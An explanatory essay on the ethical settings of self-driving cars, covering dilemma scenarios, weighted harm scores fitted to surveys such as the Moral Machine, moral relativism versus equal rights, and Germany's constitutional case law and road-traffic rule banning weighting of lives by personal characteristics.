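# Ethical settings for self-driving cars: whether a society can agree on them, and how its moral values could be surveyed and encoded

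## What an ethical setting is and how a society might choose one

The ethical setting of a self-driving car is the part of its software that determines how the car distributes harm or risk among the people inside it and on the road around it. For about a decade, philosophers, psychologists, lawyers and engineers have argued over what this setting should be and who should choose it: the manufacturer, the owner, the state, or the public through a survey.

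Much of the argument concerns dilemmas, situations in which every option harms someone. *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance* (Bergmann, Schlicht and colleagues, 2018) describes a typical one. A car drives down a street with parked vehicles on one side and a pavement on the other. A child steps out from behind the parked vehicles, too close for the car to stop. If the pavement is empty, the car should obviously swerve onto it, even though traffic law forbids driving there. If an adult is on the pavement, the car can either brake in its lane and hit the child or swerve and hit the adult. Some people would favour the child because she is young, while others would favour the adult, who did nothing careless and stayed where pedestrians have a right to feel safe.

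When a child steps into the street, a human driver has perhaps a second to react and no plan. Whether she swerves or brakes, most people will afterwards call it a reflex. The makers of a self-driving car don't have that excuse, because they write the code, or choose the examples the car learns from, months in advance. They install the same version in every car of the fleet, so their decision becomes a general rule. They can test what the car will do, and a court can later ask them why it did it.

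The common proposal that the car should just brake and stay in its lane is itself an ethical position, as Bergmann and colleagues point out, even though it seems to avoid the moral question. It most closely resembles the philosophical doctrine of doing and allowing, which holds that doing harm is worse than letting it happen, so one may let five people die rather than act in a way that kills one. Someone could hold that view after careful thought, but a car that always followed the rule would hit a child it couldn't stop for even when the pavement was empty, and few people seem to want that. Bergmann and colleagues gave volunteers in a virtual-reality car four seconds to pick a lane, and found that they were willing to drive onto the pavement if this saved more lives.

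Some engineers deny that the situation arises. David Twohig, who used to work for the robotaxi company Waymo, calls the problem a myth in Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* (2026). He holds that, in theory, a self-driving car cannot get into a position where it is unable to prevent the crash. Bergmann and colleagues expect better technology to make such crashes rarer but not to eliminate them, and the example of the child suggests why. Suppose she steps out eight metres ahead, and the car takes 0.2 seconds to react and then brakes at 8 metres per second squared, roughly what good tyres manage on a dry road. From 30 km/h the car stops after six metres, but from 50 km/h it is still travelling at about 38 km/h when it reaches her.

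So Twohig is right only if the car creeps past every row of parked vehicles, and someone has to decide how slowly. That decision weighs the passengers' time against the safety of a child who is probably not there. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) makes the same point about emergency braking, the distance a car keeps from other vehicles and how it passes cyclists. These look like technical matters but are also moral choices about who bears how much risk.

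The dilemma in the street descends from the trolley problem. Hans Welzel, a German legal scholar, discussed a version of it in 1951, and the British philosopher Philippa Foot made it famous in 1967. In Foot's version, the driver of a runaway tram can only choose between two tracks, with five men working on one and one man on the other. Most people would steer towards the one. Judith Jarvis Thomson, the American philosopher who named the problem, later described a variant in which a bystander on a footbridge can save the five only by pushing a heavy man into the trolley's path. Most people would refuse, even though the numbers are the same. Utilitarians, who judge an act by its consequences for everyone's well-being, have some difficulty justifying the difference. Thomson's explanation was that one may redirect an existing threat but may not create a new one. On that view, swerving towards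 the adult is probably permissible where it saves more people, since the car is already the threat. Unlike Foot's driver, who knows what will happen on each track, a car's software can only estimate how likely each outcome is.

### A setting in numbers

The simplest way to write an ethical setting down is as a list of weights. A weight is the number that the setting gives to a feature of an outcome, such as each person harmed or whether a pedestrian crossed lawfully. For every option *a* open to the car, the software computes a harm score

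H(a) = w₁n₁(a) + w₂n₂(a) + … + wₖnₖ(a)

where n₁(a) is the number of people of the first kind whom option *a* would harm, w₁ is the weight for that kind, and so on. The car takes the option with the lowest score.

Suppose the setting has a weight of 10 for a person on the pavement and 8 for a person who has stepped into the road without looking. These numbers are invented to show how the score works.

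| Who is at risk | Weights | Score for braking in lane | Score for swerving | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One child in the road, one adult on the pavement | 8 and 10 | 8 | 10 | Brakes in lane |
| Two children in the road, one adult on the pavement | 8 and 10 | 16 | 10 | Swerves |
| Two children in the road, one adult on the pavement | 4 and 10 | 8 | 10 | Brakes in lane |
| One child in the road, one adult on the pavement | 8 and 10, plus 3 for being a child | 11 | 10 | Swerves |

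Only the ratios between the weights matter, so doubling every weight doesn't change how the car behaves. If each person in the road has a weight of 8 and one adult off to the side has a weight of 10, the car swerves towards the adult once there are two people in the road. With weights of 4 and 10, it swerves once there are three. The rule "always brake in lane" can be included by adding a weight for leaving the lane, say 1,000, that no plausible number of children in the road will outweigh.

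The table treats every harm as certain. A more realistic score multiplies each weight by the probability of the harm, and the probabilities can matter more than the weights. In the last row, suppose braking leaves a 30% chance of seriously hurting the child, while swerving, which reduces the car's grip, leaves a 90% chance of seriously hurting the adult. Braking now scores 3.3 and swerving 9, so the car brakes in its lane despite the extra weight for children. Moral weights decide the outcome only where the physical risks are fairly close, so they are unlikely to decide most emergencies.

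*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) fits weights of this kind to answers from the Moral Machine, an online game whose visitors decided whom a self-driving car should spare. It describes each outcome by 24 moral features and gives each country its own weight for each feature. The arithmetic is the same, except that these weights measure what respondents favour, so a higher sum is better. The paper uses the Bradley–Terry model, which converts the difference *d* between two outcomes' weighted sums into the probability that a respondent chooses the higher-scoring one, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ). That probability is 50% for a difference of 0, 73% for a difference of 1 and 88% for a difference of 2. The fitted weights are those that make the answers people actually gave most probable.

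### Three meanings of consensus

Whether a society can agree on such weights depends on what counts as agreement, and people use the word "consensus" in at least three senses.

Agreement can mean that nearly everyone gives the same answer. This is a reasonable hope in the case of the child and the empty pavement, but probably unrealistic when the adult is standing on the pavement.

It can also mean a stable majority: more than half of the population gives the same answer, and still does when asked a few years later or in different words. In many surveys of the basic trolley problem, about 90% of respondents would kill one person to save five. Professional philosophers are less united. When David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed them in 2009, 68% would switch the trolley, 8% would not, and the rest held another view or could not answer. A stable majority of either size is a real finding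 about a population, but it leaves a minority who have to walk beside cars whose setting they think is wrong.

Agreement can also mean that people accept a procedure while still disagreeing about the answer, much as the losing side accepts an election. This may be all a state needs to license the cars, but a survey about dilemmas cannot measure it. Researchers would have to ask people whether they would accept the result before it was known, and then ask the losing side again afterwards.

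Bergmann and colleagues think a whole society can go beyond a vote and reach a generally acceptable agreement through reflective equilibrium, an idea they borrow from the philosopher John Rawls. In this process, people adjust their principles to fit their judgements about particular cases, and the reverse, until the two agree. Bergmann and colleagues think the resulting agreement would count as a moral justification. They also expect it to change, because living with self-driving cars will change what people find intuitive.

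### From a survey to software

A region might want its cars to follow the mean ethical values of its residents, that is, the average strength of each moral preference in a representative sample. It would then have to take seven steps in order: choose the sample, question the people in it, estimate the strength of their preferences, aggregate the estimates, filter the result for legality, encode it in software, and repeat the process.

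Researchers must be able to estimate the whole population's answers from the sample, either by choosing respondents suitably or by reweighting the answers afterwards. In the virtual-reality study by Bergmann and colleagues, 142 of the 216 participants did the experiment at Osnabrück University, and the average age was 24. That sample was good enough for finding out which factors people notice at all, which was the study's aim, but not for estimating a German average.

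Whoever writes the questionnaire also has some influence over the weights, because respondents may answer differently depending on whether a death is certain or only a risk, and whether they are asked as passengers or as pedestrians. A statistical model such as Bradley–Terry then turns the answers into numbers, and somebody has to decide how closely the model must fit the answers. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* excludes countries with fewer than 1,000 complete scenarios and those whose fitted weights reproduce less than half of the country's own choices, leaving 137 countries. The second threshold is low, since tossing a coin would reproduce about half of the choices.

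Next the region needs an aggregation rule, a method for turning many people's answers into one setting. Suppose three residents would give a child extra weights of 0, 0 and 9. The mean is 3, which makes the car in the table above swerve towards the adult, while the median is 0, which keeps the car in its lane. The result can also depend on who counts as a voter. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* treats each country as one voter, whatever its population.

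The legal filter removes or limits measured preferences that the law does not allow a car to act on. These are most likely to be preferences about personal characteristics, such as age, sex, race, disability or social status. A government commission in Germany has already drawn up rules for such decisions. If the law forbids giving any weight to age, the filter removes the extra 3 for a child and the car brakes in its lane, regardless of what the three residents wanted.

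After that, engineers have to put the surviving weights into a car that may be unable to tell a child from a short adult at dusk. In some designs, it is not obvious where the weights would go. The robotaxi company Motional has moved to a single learned system that handles everything from sensing the road to steering, according to Modern Robotics' *Motional goes fully driverless on Uber in Las Vegas* (2026). The code of such a system may not contain a harm score, so engineers would have to change the training examples or add separate checks on the system's proposed actions. Finally, if Bergmann and colleagues are right that intuitions will shift with use, the region has to repeat the survey and update the cars.

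Even if the region makes no mistakes, it will only have an accurate description of what its residents believe, and Bergmann and colleagues insist that no moral conclusion follows from such data alone. Somebody has to add a moral premise, and there are five competing views on what it should be. One is that a car should behave according to the beliefs of the society in which it drives. Defenders of equal rights reply that no measured preference, however popular, may rank one person's life below another's. Others would let each owner or passenger choose a personal setting, instead of having the state fix a mandatory one for all cars. Advocates of deliberation want citizens to hear the arguments and one another before anyone quantifies their answers. And some would give up choosing victims altogether and have regulators ensure that cars distribute risk fairly among all road users.

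### Where driverless cars operate in late 2026

Driverless cars now carry large numbers of paying passengers. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, operates in 15 US cities and lists 15 more as next (Hong 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*). In California alone, it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, according to the regulator's data (Hubbard 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). In Las Vegas, Waymo opened in September (Popa 2026, *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas*), Amazon's Zoox joined the Uber app in November, and Motional took the safety drivers out of its own Uber cars on 2 December. Tesla runs robotaxis in Austin, Dallas and Houston, in some areas with no one at the wheel (吳 2026, *機器人計程車全球競速*).

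The largest operator outside the United States is probably the Chinese company Baidu. Its Apollo Go service had reached 30 cities by October and runs fully driverless cars in Shenzhen and Dubai, according to *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026). The 30 cities seem to include some where it is only testing. London is further behind. The British company Wayve offers rides there through Uber, but they are "supervised", with a licensed driver in every car (Wayve, 2026).

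Whether dilemmas are too rare to matter depends partly on how many rides self-driving cars give. According to 吳, Waymo was giving more than 500,000 rides a week in June, or about 26 million a year. If a true dilemma came up once in ten million rides, a rate assumed only for illustration, Waymo alone would face two or three a year.

It is not known whether any of these companies, or any government that licenses them, uses surveyed moral values. Neither the press nor the research literature appears to have reported a case. That is weak evidence that none exists, since companies have commercial reasons to keep their software secret, and official rules, in China or the United Kingdom for instance, may contain provisions that reporters have missed. Still, if many engineers share Twohig's view, it would not be surprising if no company had tried.

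## The case for programming cars by what a population believes

Two largely separate arguments support programming cars to follow the moral beliefs of the people around them. The practical argument is that people will refuse cars whose ethics they reject. If the cars are safer than human drivers, every year of refusal leads to avoidable deaths. The other argument comes from metaethics, the part of philosophy that asks what moral claims are and what, if anything, makes them true. If a society's beliefs determine what is right there, then programming a car to follow them is morally right rather than a concession to public opinion.

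Someone can accept the practical argument and still think the metaethical one hopeless. Even a person who is certain that the public is wrong about whom a car should spare may prefer a car with slightly wrong ethical settings on the road now to a perfect one in ten years.

### The cost of refusal

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) gave the best-known version of the practical argument in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*. They cite an estimate that self-driving cars could eliminate up to 90% of traffic accidents, so delaying the cars could lead to many deaths. Suppose that self-driving cars, once everyone uses them, would prevent 2,000 of a country's 3,000 road deaths a year, and that the morally best setting would save five more lives a year than the setting the public likes. If insisting on the best setting delays the cars by a year, 2,000 more people die, and the better setting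 would take 400 years to save as many. These figures are invented, but the real ones are probably just as lopsided, because ordinary crashes are much more common than dilemmas.

Bonnefon and colleagues ran six online surveys of Americans in 2015. In one, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its only passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, 23% approved of the sacrifice when it would save one pedestrian. Participants also rated how likely they were to buy such cars, on a scale up to 100. The median was 50 for a car that would protect its passengers at all costs and 19 for one that would sacrifice the buyer and a relative to save more people. In the last survey, the median was 59 if the government did not regulate the cars and 21 if it required them to minimise casualties. Bonnefon and colleagues concluded that such a requirement might delay adoption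 long enough to cause more deaths than it prevented.

This weakens the practical argument for following a population's moral beliefs. The participants believed that the casualty-minimising car was the moral one, but they didn't want to buy it. Following their beliefs would have put off buyers, so a government that wanted quick adoption would have let the cars protect their passengers. The practical argument therefore supports whatever setting people will tolerate, which may not be the one they believe is right.

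The gap may be narrower for robotaxis, since a passenger is choosing a car for a ten-minute ride rather than one that will drive her children to school for years. Bonnefon and colleagues warned that the answers they collected might not last, because the public debate had only just begun.

Edmond Awad, one of the creators of the Moral Machine, uses the argument more modestly in Behavioral Scientist's *Your (Future) Car's Moral Compass*. He expects approval of a car that makes passengers safer at the expense of jaywalkers to vary between countries with the strength of the rule of law, so the same car might sell well in one country and provoke protests in another. But he doesn't think programmers or regulators should be bound by the public's preferences. He writes that the public can be ill-informed and biased, and he finds some of its answers troubling, such as the tendency to spare people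 of higher status. A regulator who agreed with Awad would use the survey to predict where she will meet resistance, and might still decide against the majority.

### Whether ethical settings are what people worry about

Many people are reluctant to ride in self-driving cars. In *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*, Bishop (2026) reports that 71% of American adults would be not too comfortable or not at all comfortable riding in one. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) puts the share of uncomfortable adults at 57% across 29 countries, based on interviews from late 2022 to early 2026. In YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, Britons are the most wary of the eight nationalities, with 73% uneasy.

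Riding in a driverless car may make people more comfortable with the technology. Bishop found that 40% of Americans who had ridden in one would be extremely or very comfortable in one, compared with 5% of those who hadn't, although people who were already comfortable were presumably more willing to get in. Having the cars nearby doesn't seem to be enough. According to *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026), most residents of Los Angeles County still doubt that robotaxis are safe, and only 5% had used one recently.

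Few of these people seem to have ethical settings in mind. In JD Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026), 60% of American vehicle owners named personal safety as a concern, 58% the handling of emergencies and 51% performance in conditions such as bad weather and heavy traffic. Most of those who named emergencies were probably wondering whether the car would cope at all, though the

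answer could also cover the choice of whom to hit. In AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026), 80.6% of drivers were very or extremely concerned about malfunctions in fully self-driving cars, 71.7% about cost, 68.1% about hacking and 61.4% about data privacy. The foundation did not offer ethics as an answer, so we can't tell from its figures how many people would have picked it.

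The insurance comparison site Quotezone did include ethical dilemmas among the answers in a British survey. Visavadia (2025), in *Motorists back away from self-driving cars*, reports that 10% of opponents named ethical dilemmas in emergencies, while nearly a quarter named safety, 18% malfunctions and 17% the lack of human control. But this ranking also depends on which answers were offered. Job losses don't appear among the Quotezone answers, yet Jervis (2026), in *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars*, reports that Britons fear them most.

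If people avoid self-driving cars because they expect the cars to break down, a more popular ethical setting will do little to change their minds, but information about crashes might. Pew Research Center's *Americans cautious about the deployment of driverless cars* describes a 2021 survey in which 71% of Americans said that mandatory accident reports would make the cars more acceptable to them, and 87% wanted tougher safety tests than for ordinary vehicles.

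A weaker version of the practical argument still holds, because people may not worry about ethical settings until they have seen one at work. Bonnefon and colleagues expected even very rare crashes of this kind to be widely publicized and to strongly influence people's decisions, because they are so upsetting. If someone filmed a car swerving into a pedestrian to save its passenger, a minor worry could become the main one within a week, and no earlier poll would have predicted that. A cautious company would therefore avoid any setting that most of the public would find abhorrent. But many settings pass that test, so the company has no practical reason to match the population's average exactly.

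### If a society's beliefs make an action right

Pölzler (2021), in *The Relativistic Car*, considers a much stronger idea. Thomas Pölzler, a philosopher at the University of Graz, notes that almost everyone who writes about the ethics of self-driving cars assumes moral universalism, the view that one true morality applies to all people, whatever they or their societies happen to believe. Moral relativism is the view that the truth of a moral judgement depends on the beliefs, traditions or feelings of some person or group. Pölzler works with a simple version of it:

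An action is right in society S if, and only if, most members of S believe that it is right.

Suppose most people in country A believe a car should spare a child rather than an adult, and most people in country B believe the opposite. The relativist says that sparing the child is right in A and wrong in B. The universalist has to say that the majority in one country is mistaken, though she may add that nobody should force those people to change their minds.

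Pölzler calls a car built on this view a relativistic car. He explores the idea but says he does not endorse it. He thinks nobody knows whether universalism or relativism is true. Philosophers have worked out in detail how a universalist's car should behave, so he wants them to do the same for a relativist's.

Pölzler first appeals to moral diversity to show that relativism deserves the effort. Cultures disagree about loyalty, authority and purity, and apparently about self-driving cars too. If one morality held everywhere, at least one whole culture would be wrong in each of these disagreements. Pölzler finds it implausible that so many people could be wrong about so much, and thinks a better explanation is that each culture has its own moral truth.

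He also lists the replies that a relativist would have to answer. People who seem to disagree about morals may really disagree about facts. Two people may differ over abortion because they differ over whether a fetus can feel pain. People in one country might judge jaywalkers harshly because its pedestrian lights change quickly, so nobody has a good reason to ignore them. A culture may also get a universal truth wrong because its members are irrational or biased in their own favour. And widespread disagreement could lead someone to nihilism, the view that there are no moral truths, instead of relativism.

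The weakest step is probably the assumption that whole cultures aren't widely wrong about morality. Slaveholding societies seem to be an obvious counterexample. A relativist today can call slavery wrong by the standards of her own society, but she can't say the people who approved of it were mistaken. For self-driving cars, Awad reports that most countries agree on the direction of the main preferences but differ in their strength. If one country would give a child an extra weight of 3 and another would give 1, it's not obvious that either has a moral truth the other lacks.

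Pölzler's other argument is about what ordinary people take morality to be. He thinks philosophers who analyse the concept of rightness should respect how lay people use it, or their analysis won't matter to anyone's life. Hagop Sarkissian and colleagues found that the more they stressed the cultural distance between two people who disagreed, the less their participants treated the question as having one universal answer. In a study by Pölzler and Jennifer Wright, many more participants thought that both sides of a moral disagreement could be right than that only one side or neither could be. These findings count against philosophers' earlier assumption that lay people are universalists, and Pölzler takes them as some reason to prefer relativism, though not a conclusive one.

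Questionnaire answers seem to be better evidence of what people mean by "right" than of whether they are correct. The answers may also depend on how much is at stake, since someone who says in a questionnaire that both sides of a moral disagreement can be right might not say so about a car that had killed her child.

### What the car does at a border

In Pölzler's main example, taken from the Moral Machine, a car's brakes fail. If it stays on course, it will kill a boy crossing against the signal, and if it swerves, it will kill an adult crossing lawfully. If a lawful pedestrian again has a weight of 10 and an unlawful one 8, the car spares the boy only if the extra weight for a child is more than 2. If people in one country would add 3 on average and people in a neighbouring country would add 1, the car kills the adult in the first country and the boy in the second.

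Moral Machine respondents in China's group of countries gave less weight to youth than those in Russia's, so Pölzler imagines a drive from Russia to China. The relativistic car would give the boy less weight after crossing the border and more on the way back. It follows the beliefs of the people where it is driving, whoever built or owns it, because those people's lives depend on its setting. If most drivers in a town race through zebra crossings but think this is wrong, the car should slow down, because it follows people's beliefs rather than their behaviour.

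### Society, majority, moral, belief

Pölzler admits that his definition doesn't explain what counts as a society, a majority, a moral belief or a belief. A programmer would need to know all four, and changing how any one of them is defined can reverse what the car does.

A society could be a group of countries, a single country, or a region such as Bavaria or South Carolina. Suppose 60% of a country's people live in the north and 40% in the south, and that 40% of northerners and 70% of southerners think the car should spare the boy. Across the whole country, 52% want to spare him. If the country is one society, the car spares the boy everywhere. If the north and the south are separate societies, it kills him in the north. The choice of society matters more if most disagreement is within countries. Bautista and colleagues found this pattern when they studied people's comfort with driverless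 cars and two other uses of machines. Differences between countries accounted for only 5 to 7% of the variation. They didn't ask about crashes, but if moral beliefs follow the same pattern, a national border would be a rather arbitrary place to change the cars' settings.

"Majority" is no easier to define. The 52% above are a simple majority but well short of two-thirds. The same difficulty arises in a real survey. In 2021, Pew asked Americans whom a driverless car should put first if an accident is unavoidable, and 40% said the passengers, 18% said the people outside, and 41% were unsure. No answer has a majority, so neither setting is right on Pölzler's definition. If the pollsters drop everyone who was unsure, 69% of the rest favour the passengers, which is enough even for a two-thirds rule.

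Pölzler distinguishes moral beliefs from personal preferences and social conventions, but philosophers disagree about how to draw the distinction. It affects survey answers. The people Bonnefon and colleagues surveyed favoured minimising casualties when asked what was moral, but preferred a car that protected them when asked what they would buy. A pollster who asks "What should the car do?" can't easily tell whether a respondent is stating a moral belief or a personal preference.

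Finally, a belief can be a gut reaction or the product of careful thought. The volunteers in Bergmann and colleagues' virtual reality study had four seconds to choose a lane, so their choices were close to gut reactions. They might have chosen differently with time to consider the arguments. Some relativists might start instead from a society's general values, such as care or fairness, but then they would have to explain how to use a value like fairness to choose between a boy and an adult.

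If the people who run the survey defined each word themselves, their choices would help determine whom the car kills, as well as the population's beliefs. They could ask the population to choose the definitions, but first they would have to decide whose answers to count.

### The advantages Pölzler claims

Pölzler argues that such a car would have several advantages that don't depend on whether relativism is true. He expects people to adopt self-driving cars faster if they agree with the cars' ethical settings. This is the practical argument again, and it has the same weakness, because people may buy a car that doesn't act the way they think is right.

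Pölzler also points out that all the cars in a society would behave consistently. In a pile-up, if some cars avoid a boy on one side of the road and others avoid an adult on the other side, both may die, whereas cars with a common setting would spare at least one of them. This counts against letting each owner choose a setting but, as Pölzler says, not against universalism, because a universalist's cars would all behave alike too.

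Another advantage of relativism is that it leaves less moral uncertainty. A universalist has to choose between utilitarianism, contractualism, many kinds of deontology (the family of theories based on duties and rights) and other theories, each with different implications for crashes, and has a high risk of choosing wrongly. A relativist only has to answer the hard but empirical question of what people believe. But this advantage depends on assuming relativism, and Pölzler thinks we are not entitled to be confident that it is true. If there is, say, an even chance that universalism is true, there is an even chance that surveying people's beliefs is the wrong way to decide how cars should be programmed.

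The most attractive advantage is probably that no country would impose its morals on another. Pölzler expected most self-driving cars to come from the United States, Germany and Japan, and feared that a single worldwide setting would amount to "moral colonialism". People who resented it might keep the cars out and lose the safety benefits. Since he wrote, Chinese cars have started carrying passengers in Dubai, so the imposed values could now come from more countries than he foresaw. But objecting to this doesn't require relativism, since a universalist who believes in self-government can also hold that the people of Dubai should have the final say over cars there. The relativistic car also still imposes the majority's values on everyone else within each country.

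### From what people believe to what a car should do

Critics of both arguments often begin with the gap between "is" and "ought", which Bergmann and colleagues also stress. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019) point out in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* that "few people are honest" doesn't imply that dishonesty is ethical.

One can close the gap by adding a moral premise, for example that machines ought to reflect the preferences and values we observe in people. Kim and colleagues reject that premise because most people cheat a little and whole societies have condoned slavery and racism. A preference may be nothing more than prejudice. Engineers can keep the bad examples away from the machine, but then its ethics come from the engineers' own principles, which they should state and defend.

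Kim and colleagues apply this to the Moral Machine, whose visitors compared people by age, sex, fitness and social status, but not by race. They argue that leaving race out is already an ethical choice, though the designers could defend it as a way to keep racial bias out of the cars. The omission makes the results inaccurate as a description of a culture, because many people do hold racial prejudices, and the results still aren't sound as ethics, because nobody has examined the preferences that remain.

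The objection refutes any argument that goes straight from a survey to a setting, but it is weaker against the two arguments above. The practical argument rests on a moral premise that hardly anyone disputes, that we should prevent deaths on the road. Its defenders can also consistently leave race out of the survey, since cars that ranked people by race would cause the outrage they want to avoid. The relativist's premise is that a society's moral beliefs determine what is right there. Slavery is a counterexample to this premise if enough people approved of it, but petty cheating is not, because most people who cheat presumably believe that cheating is wrong. The relativist also has no obvious reason to leave race out of the survey, since on her view a ranking by race would be right if most people's moral beliefs included one.

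Pölzler himself acknowledges that if most members of a society believed cars should always favour white people over people of colour, or men over women, the relativistic car ought to do so. He calls such settings outrageous and thinks the philosopher David Wong has the best reply. Wong holds that a society's beliefs determine what is right only within limits grounded in human nature and the human condition. Under such limits, one society's cars could rightly spare the boy and another's the adult, but no society's cars could rightly favour white people or men. Pölzler finds relativism most plausible in this qualified form. But someone must then work out the universal limits, and philosophers disagree about those too, so the relativist loses part of her advantage in moral certainty. A country's constitution might supply such limits in practice, but those limits could themselves rest on local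 beliefs.

Pölzler also doubts that the problem would often arise. He writes that few societies may want strongly racist or sexist cars, and that human rights law would sometimes restrain those that do. As evidence, he mentions that Moral Machine participants in every group of countries tended to favour women over men. This is not very reassuring, because if it is wrong to rank lives by sex, the majorities in the data already want something wrong, though they favour the opposite sex from the one in his example.

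Pölzler takes misuse more seriously. Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge who led Germany's commission on the ethics of self-driving cars, said in an interview that China might program cars to spare people with high scores in its social-credit system, which rewards and penalises citizens for their conduct. Pölzler adds that rich people might bribe officials or manufacturers to make the roads safer for themselves and their families. A car that ranked people by social credit would be relativistic only if most Chinese people believed that cars should do this, but a government could claim that they did.

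A defender can reply that someone could tamper with a universal setting too. Pölzler accepts this but thinks relativism makes tampering easier. A relativist setting would change whenever a new survey showed that beliefs had changed, so an illegitimate change would be harder to notice. Surveys are also easier to rig than philosophical arguments. A government or company could reword the scenarios, question only certain groups, drop inconvenient results or make up the data.

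Publishing the questionnaire, the anonymised answers and the resulting weights would make most of these tricks riskier, because outsiders could recalculate the weights and independent pollsters could repeat the survey. A government that bans independent polling could still invent the result. In a similar call for openness, Awad suggests that developers concentrate for now on making the cars' algorithms transparent and accessible to the public.

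## The case for putting equal rights above measured preferences

Publishing a survey's data helps outsiders detect fraud, but even an honest survey can find that most people want something unjust. Defenders of equal rights hold that a car must not act on some preferences, however many people share them. If 95% of a region's residents want cars to spare rich people before poor ones, researchers may report that preference, but engineers should not program cars to follow it.

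Putting equal rights first does not require thinking the majority ignorant. Ronald Dworkin, an American legal philosopher who described rights as trumps over the general welfare, distinguished between what people want for themselves and what they want others to get. Suppose a town has 90 younger residents and 10 older ones, all of whom want to survive a crash. A setting that counts each of these wishes once treats all 100 as equals. If the town also counts a wish by the 90 that cars give older people less weight, the 10 lose protection because of how their neighbours value their lives. Dworkin argued that a government should not count wishes about what others get, which are almost all that surveys about dilemmas ask for.

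Equality alone doesn't determine whether a car may choose whom to save by comparing the number of victims. If each person's wish to survive counts once, five people outweigh one. A follower of Immanuel Kant, who held that nobody may treat a person merely as a means, might refuse to sacrifice one person for any number of others. Both views would rule out giving people more or less weight because of their wealth, but they would lead to different programming for a car heading toward a group. German lawyers have argued about this conflict in detail, and Germany was the first country to write part of an answer into its traffic law.

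### From the German constitution to the traffic code

Article 1 of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, makes human dignity inviolable. Its third paragraph, reprinted in *The Basic Law Cornerstone of our society*, binds the legislature, the executive and the judiciary to the basic rights. Carmakers are not on that list, so parliament needs an ordinary statute to bind them directly.

Article 3(1) of Germany's 1949 constitution, which Legislationline gives in translation, makes everyone equal before the law. Under Article 3(3), the state may not favour or disfavour anyone because of sex, parentage, race, language, homeland and origin, faith, or religious or political opinions. In 1994 parliament added that the state may not put anyone at a disadvantage because of a disability. Age is not on the list, and German law routinely treats people differently by age, for instance in pensions and driving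 licences.

The constitutional case closest to the dilemma of a self-driving car is about shooting down hijacked planes. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 and a 2003 incident in which an armed man circled Frankfurt's banking district in a hijacked aircraft, Germany's parliament allowed the defence minister to order the air force to shoot down a plane that someone was about to use as a weapon. The Federal Constitutional Court declared the provision void in its *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006). It held that the federal government had no power to use military weapons in this way, and that it could not in any case authorise the killing of innocent people on board.

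The judges began from the principle that every human life is equally valuable and that people have dignity whatever their characteristics, health, achievements or social status. The state may therefore not treat anyone as a mere object. Passengers on a hijacked plane can neither leave nor influence what happens. If the state kills them to save people on the ground, it alone decides whether they live, and in the judges' view this treats them as objects.

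The judges also rejected the main defences of the law. Boarding a plane doesn't mean consenting to be shot down, and passengers don't become part of the weapon. The constitution protects every life equally, however long it will last, so it doesn't matter that the passengers will probably die within minutes anyway. The state must also protect the people on the ground, but only by constitutional means. The hijackers' position is different, because the state would be holding them responsible for what they had chosen to do.

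People who want the car to spare a child often say that she has more years to lose. Although Article 3(3) doesn't mention age, this reason fails if, as the Federal Constitutional Court held, the number of years left makes no difference to how strongly the state must protect a life.

In 2016 the German transport minister appointed the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), chaired by Udo Di Fabio. Its fourteen members included lawyers, philosophers, an auxiliary bishop, managers from Daimler and Volkswagen, and the president of the country's largest motoring club. They wrote twenty rules. Under those on dilemmas, cars should drive so defensively that dilemmas don't arise, but if harm is unavoidable, the car must accept damage to property or animals to prevent injury to people. The members admitted that this could go wrong, for example if the damaged property is a road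 tanker and its oil spills.

For choices between people, the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving adopted four principles in its ninth rule:

- The software must not distinguish between people by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution.
- It must not offset victims against one another.
- General programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.
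- People who take part in creating the risk must not sacrifice people who don't.

The ban on deciding by age goes further than the list in Article 3(3), which doesn't include age. In TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, Christoph Lütge, a business ethicist who sat on the commission, bases the ban on Article 1 instead. Asked whether a car should hit a child or an older person, he replies that it shouldn't decide by age, because human dignity is inviolable. Under the general equality clause, the state can justify some differences in treatment if it has a good enough reason. But German lawyers don't weigh dignity against other interests, so the car couldn't give a child even slightly more weight.

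One could object that Germany already uses age in matters of life and death. Children get extra priority for donor kidneys, and hardly anyone regards this as an insult to adults. But a surgeon who gives a kidney to a child takes nothing from an adult's body, whereas a car that swerves away from a child may kill an adult who was in no danger. The objection is stronger when the car will hit one of the two whatever it does, because age would then break a tie between two people with an equal claim, much as it does on a waiting list.

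Parliament made part of the ninth rule binding in section 1e of the Road Traffic Act, which has been in force since 28 July 2021, according to the Library of Congress' *Germany* (2021). The wording is in the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), the government bill that parliament passed almost unchanged. Every self-driving car must have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce damage. The system must give human life the highest priority, and if it can't avoid endangering one life or another, it may not weight those lives by personal characteristics.

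The section doesn't define personal characteristics, but the German government named age, sex, and physical or mental constitution in its written reasons for the bill, and a court would probably follow those reasons. The section refers to unavoidable *Gefährdung*, or endangerment, so the ban covers unequal risks as well as certain deaths.

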